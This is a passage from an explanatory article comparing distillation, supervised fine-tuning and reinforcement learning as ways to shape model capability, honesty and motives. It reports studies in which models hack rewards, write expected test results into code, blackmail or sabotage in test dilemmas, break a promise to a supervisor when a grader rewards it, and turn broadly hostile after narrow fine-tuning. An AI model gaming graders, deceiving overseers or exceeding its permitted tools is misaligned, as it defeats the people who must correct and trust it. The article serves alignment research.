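Beam's student used no outcome reward, yet it beat its teachers on several tests. It scored 67.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 62.2 for the agent teacher, and 35.1 on a banking task with tools, compared with 26.0 for the conversation teacher. Both teachers supervised some of the tool-use training, so the student could combine their strengths. It scored lower on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, with 40.2 against 43.4.

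Meta used a different order of stages for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on consumer hardware. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes SFT followed by on-policy distillation from the much larger Muse Spark, and then RL. Ending with RL gives the student a chance to improve on what it copied from Muse Spark. Meta found that RL consistently produced better results after distillation than directly after SFT. It also limited SFT to about one pass through each dataset to preserve entropy.

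| Model | Where SFT comes in | Teachers | Reward for outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | First stage, before the specialists' RL | Mostly RL-trained specialists | Added to the teacher's signal |
| DeepSeek-V4 | First stage for each specialist | More than ten specialists | Only in the specialists' training |
| Beam | First stage for each teacher and for the student | Two | Only in the teachers' training |
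| Muse Glimmer | First stage for the student | One larger model | RL after distillation |

Others have adopted the multi-teacher form. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a student with twelve specialist teachers, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra as having more than ten teachers.

### When distillation fails

Training with a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. *MOPD* (2026) compares two mathematics teachers for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. One was trained with RL from the same origin as the student, and the other, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was much larger but had a different distribution. When the loss used only the sampled tokens, the student scored 51.5 on one benchmark with the related teacher and 45.6 with the stronger one. When the loss covered the teacher's most likely tokens, the student scored 51.8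 with the related teacher, but training with the stronger one collapsed around step 18 and the score ended at 0.9.

Cui and colleagues studied another collapse, in which Qwen3-4B taught the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The loss went down smoothly, as in a successful run. But by the end, 99.4% of the student's responses ran into the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's own responses hit the limit only 2.1% of the time and never showed such repetition. (Accuracy still rose, from 0.2% to 5.4%.)

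The teacher's scores had been rewarding this behaviour. When Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's responses by those scores, overlong and repetitive ones ranked highest. A likely reason is that once a passage has repeated a few times, another repetition is easy to predict, so even a teacher that would never have started the loop gives it a high probability. Training the student on its own text shifts exposure bias to the teacher, which has to score text unlike anything it writes.

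A low reverse KL always means that the teacher assigns the behaviour a high probability, which is why Thinking Machines had called the measure "unhackable". But the probability a teacher assigns to strange text can be a poor guide to the text's quality. Cui and colleagues describe the collapse as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend.

Merging several teachers can fail in ways that are harder to notice. Reflection worried that Beam might reason well only on prompts resembling the reasoning teacher's data and converse well only on prompts resembling the conversation teacher's data. Its engineers tested this by hiding hard reasoning problems inside conversational requests. The models still reasoned well, but they sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they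 behaved like the conversation teacher.

Cui and colleagues found two remedies for the repetitive student that didn't change the teacher. Excluding from training any responses that hit the length limit raised average accuracy by about three points. Running SFT before distillation also helped, because the student then generated fewer of the bad responses that the teacher would have rewarded.

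## What each signal teaches about honesty and motives

Anyone who reads the repetitive student's answers can see that its high scores don't reflect good answers. A model that gives good answers for a bad reason is harder to spot. It might state a lucky guess as fact, or be honest only because honesty gets a good grade. People disagree about whether SFT or RL is more likely to produce such a model.

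One position is that demonstrations are safer because SFT never grades the model's own answers, so it can't reinforce a cheat that happens to work. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how current models routinely do things their developers didn't intend in order to score well, such as writing the expected test results into their code. Christiano (2026), a co-inventor of RL from human feedback, argues in the lectures *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that today's training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes makes them cheat more cleverly. This worry is the main reason to prefer pure imitation, though neither source proposes going back to it.

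The opposing view is that imitation teaches a model to sound more knowledgeable than it is, and that only grading the model's own answers corrects this. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this argument in 2023.

### Demonstrations of unfamiliar facts

Schulman spoke at Berkeley that April, in a lecture available as Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he said models hallucinate (invent facts) in two ways. Sometimes they complete a familiar pattern without expressing their uncertainty, and sometimes they guess wrong.

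His argument about SFT concerns the first kind. Suppose a demonstration gives "1931" as the year a bridge opened. If the model learned the date in pre-training, the demonstration teaches it to report what it knows. If it didn't, SFT still raises the probability of "1931". Over thousands of such examples, the model may learn a general habit of giving precise dates whether or not it knows them.

Writing "I don't know" in the demonstration doesn't solve the problem, because a model that does know the date then learns to withhold it. The right demonstration depends on what the model knows, which the person writing it can't see.

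In RL the model's own success rate can settle the matter. Give a correct answer 1 point, an admission of ignorance 0, and a wrong answer $-c$. If the model would be right with probability $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - c(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when $p > c/(1+c)$. With $c = 3$, the model does best by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. For this to work, something inside the model must track how likely it is to be right, and Schulman thought that something did.

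Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about SFT in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted factual questions by how reliably a pre-trained Google model could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its wrong answers to questions it could previously answer increased roughly linearly. Stopping training early avoided much of the harm.

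This fits Schulman's argument, but the model might instead have forgotten old facts while learning new ones, without learning to bluff. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) addresses the same problem and includes a "forgetting law."

*Teaching Claude Why*, a more recent post by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), compares two ways to teach a model the contents of Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how its model Claude should think and act. Some models trained on ordinary documents, and others on chats in which a user asks about the same information and the assistant answers. The models that trained on documents did better on every test of factual recall and hallucination. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the chats may teach a model that the information is true, but also that the assistant makes things up when someone asks about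 this subject.

Both versions used next-token training without rewards, so RL isn't the only remedy. Developers can put new facts in documents and use chat demonstrations only for facts the model already knows.

### Grades that reward guessing

If a wrong answer carries no penalty, $c$ is zero and answering has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most evaluations work this way, and that hallucinations persist because developers optimise models to do well on them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH, IFEval and SWE-bench among the benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

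RL with right-or-wrong rewards often uses the same rule. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a question the model can't answer. Five are guesses, one of which happens to be right, and three are admissions of ignorance. These are the advantages with and without a penalty for wrong answers:

| Response | No penalty | Wrong answers cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess (1) | +2.65 | +1.98 |
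| Wrong guess (4) | −0.38 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" (3) | −0.38 | +0.54 |

Without the penalty, an honest admission gets the same negative advantage as a wrong guess, and the five guesses have a positive average. With the penalty, the guesses average −0.32 and training favours the admission.

Learned rewards can have a similar fault. If people prefer long, confident answers, a reward model will learn that preference, and RL may then reinforce answers with made-up details.

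Kalai and colleagues also explain why pre-training leaves so many errors to correct. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen one often enough can't tell the true date from a plausible false one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the pre-trained model to get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper on the same problem, argued that good text predictors should hallucinate even under ideal conditions.

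"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, since adding a few more hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess when unsure in place.

So Schulman's case for RL depends on how answers are graded. Developers can also address his objection to SFT by sampling a model's answers, replacing them with "I don't know" on questions it usually gets wrong, and running SFT on the result. This requires a grader, as rejection sampling does. The method works because its training data reflect what the model knows, unlike ordinary demonstrations.

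### Demonstrations of good conduct, with and without reasons

Most of Kutasov and colleagues' post is about conduct. Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it can pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and averaged its rate of misbehaviour over the three tests:

| SFT data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
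|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice before a final rewrite | – | 19% |

(The post also describes the rate after training on advice as zero.)

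The second row is the surprising one. Every response in about 10,000 transcripts showed the assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the tests, yet this removed only a third of the misbehaviour. To get the third row, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about values such as honesty while it wrote the responses, then deleted those instructions before training. The action was still right, but the response now tended to explain why. (The explanations were part of the visible answer. None of these datasets used a hidden chain of thought.)

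In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it. For the final rewrite, Claude compared each response with the relevant part of the constitution and revised it. Most of the benefit disappeared without that step.

The researchers also ran automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations than the tests. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audits, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on the test-like dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Demonstrations of the answer alone transferred poorly, as they did on reasoning tasks.

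Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can make a model look safer than it is, because the training improves the test score but leaves other behaviour mostly unchanged.

Training on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well, also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they hadn't fully adopted the character they could describe.

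One result counts against using a learned score to pick demonstrations. The researchers filtered the test-like transcripts with the preference model from their RL training, and the results were even worse than with the simple filter for right actions. They believe the preference model judged such situations poorly. SFT gives the model no score to exploit during training, but errors in the score used to select its data can still affect what it learns.

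### Bad demonstrations with broad effects

Betley, Evans and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that SFT on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts some of these answers, including advising a bored user to try expired medicines and choosing Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

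In a control experiment, the responses contained the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. The model trained on these responses didn't become hostile. The SFT loss covered the same code in both cases, so the difference must come from what the code implied about the assistant in each context.

Traits other than bad intent also spread this way. In follow-up work, a model that had learned to use 19th-century names for birds started to express 19th-century opinions about women.

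Others have found emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models after SFT on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which summarises this work, adds that such models can still refuse openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals could miss the change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, find that the effect is broad but uneven. A model's internal activations before the narrow SFT partly predicted which questions it later answered badly. This suggests that the examples draw on associations the model already has, which is consistent with the elicitation view of SFT.

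It can also be hard to confirm that a remedy has worked. In an interview by Qureshi, Evans describes a model trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. The model generally behaved well but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea.

All this weakens the claim that demonstrations are safe. Developers can at least read a dataset before training on it, whereas in RL they can't know in advance what the model will write. But reading the data doesn't reveal everything a model will learn from it. Evans and colleagues had a model that favored owls write sequences of numbers, and a related model trained on those numbers came to favor owls more. Since models now write many demonstrations, some of their traits may pass to the models trained on them without appearing in the text.

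### Whether RL teaches a model to please its grader

A model that tries to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one that tries to please its grader, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tells the two apart by changing what the model believes about the grader.

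They make two copies of a model and train each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards some feature $f$ and another authority, such as the developer, that wants the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences are swapped. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

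If the documents only drew attention to $f$, both copies would use it more and the gap would stay near zero. A large gap means behaviour follows the grader rather than the other authority. The researchers used false beliefs rather than prompt instructions because a capable model might recognise such instructions as a test.

They applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-only RL run of OpenAI's o3. For harmless coding-style features, such as the choice of quotation marks, the grader gap tended to grow over the run, while gaps between other authorities changed little.

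In a test of honesty, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. These are the rates at which it broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

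The late checkpoint could be very honest, but its honesty depended heavily on whether it believed that honesty paid.

The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend also varied between tests. But the method passed two checks. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on tasks raised its average grader gap on one coding feature from 33 to 86 points. The researchers then used SFT to make copies of that model, each eager to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, they could use the measure to identify which of the three each copy was trained to please.

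That second check bears on the dispute in another way, because it shows that demonstrations alone can teach a model to please a grader.

RL doesn't always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and didn't find the effect. The difference may be due to the amount of RL, since o3's run was probably much larger, or to the tasks or the models.

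It is also unclear how far cheating learned from rewards spreads. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude in the most exploitable RL environments they could find. The model often cheated on graded tasks, but it was no worse than the regular model on ethical questions unless grading was made obvious. This change was narrower than the one from training on insecure code. However, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark and colleagues, cites earlier work in which training on overt cheating increased misbehaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

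### How a trait spreads during training

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, offer a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during RL. A simple version of the idea needs only the advantage. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of a response by $1 + \eta A$, where $\eta$ is a small step size and the average advantage is zero. If a share $p$ of responses has some trait, that share changes by

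$$\Delta p = \eta\, \text{Cov}(A, \text{trait}) = \eta\, p(1-p)\left(\bar A_{\text{with}} - \bar A_{\text{without}}\right)$$

where the last bracket is the difference in average advantage between responses with and without the trait. Biologists know this relation as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

A trait can therefore spread without causing any reward if it tends to occur in responses that score well, but it can't spread if no response has it. With the same difference in advantage, a trait present in half of responses grows 250 times as fast as one present in one response in 1,000. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirms this in a toy policy trained with GRPO. Traits became more or less common according to their correlation with reward, and absent traits stayed absent.

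The variety of training tasks may also affect which traits spread. A trick for passing one kind of programming test earns reward only on that kind of test, while working out what the grader rewards may help on many kinds of task. *Physics of RL* therefore hypothesizes that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out rare.

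This seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that more varied RL environments improved Claude's conduct faster. But variety favours any general strategy, including both good judgment and pleasing the grader. If the two earn the same reward, RL does not favour either, and the result depends heavily on how common each was when RL began.

Unlike RL, SFT reproduces traits whether or not they help. If the model fits the data fully, a trait that appears in 5% of demonstrations will appear in about 5% of responses. SFT can also introduce a trait the model lacked, which RL can then select. This is why Geodesic Research, a non-profit, works on giving models a robustly aligned starting point. It thinks long RL on capabilities may be the most critical source of misalignment.

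Kutasov and colleagues have some evidence that the benefits of training on constitutional documents last through later RL. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them with this training, then ran the same RL on each. Those three kept their advantage. However, the RL rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did little to push the models away from what they had learned. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

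### Comparing the two signals

None of these experiments compares the motives that SFT and RL produce when the same model is trained on the same situations. The SFT studies mostly use data chosen to show good or bad character, while the o3 run rewarded success at tasks, so a difference in their results could come from the training content as easily as from the signal.

The closest comparison suggests that the content of training matters more than the choice between SFT and RL. Kutasov and colleagues report that RL on their prompts, with rewards that match the intended conduct, had similar effects to SFT, though they give no figures. OpenAI has also used RL to teach truthfulness, humility and concern for people's well-being. According to The Decoder, adding a small share of this training improved scores on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including some in subjects the training hadn't covered.

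But those benchmarks measure behaviour, and a model that pleases graders might also do well on them. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) distinguishes between training that changes a model's actions and training that changes its motivations, and warns that people can't yet predict the second kind well. SFT has the same ambiguity, since a model could match a demonstration of honesty because it cares about the truth or because it is copying an honest-sounding assistant. Applying the grader-gap test to Claude after training on advice and to OpenAI's model after training on beneficial traits would show whether their better conduct depends on what they believe is being graded.
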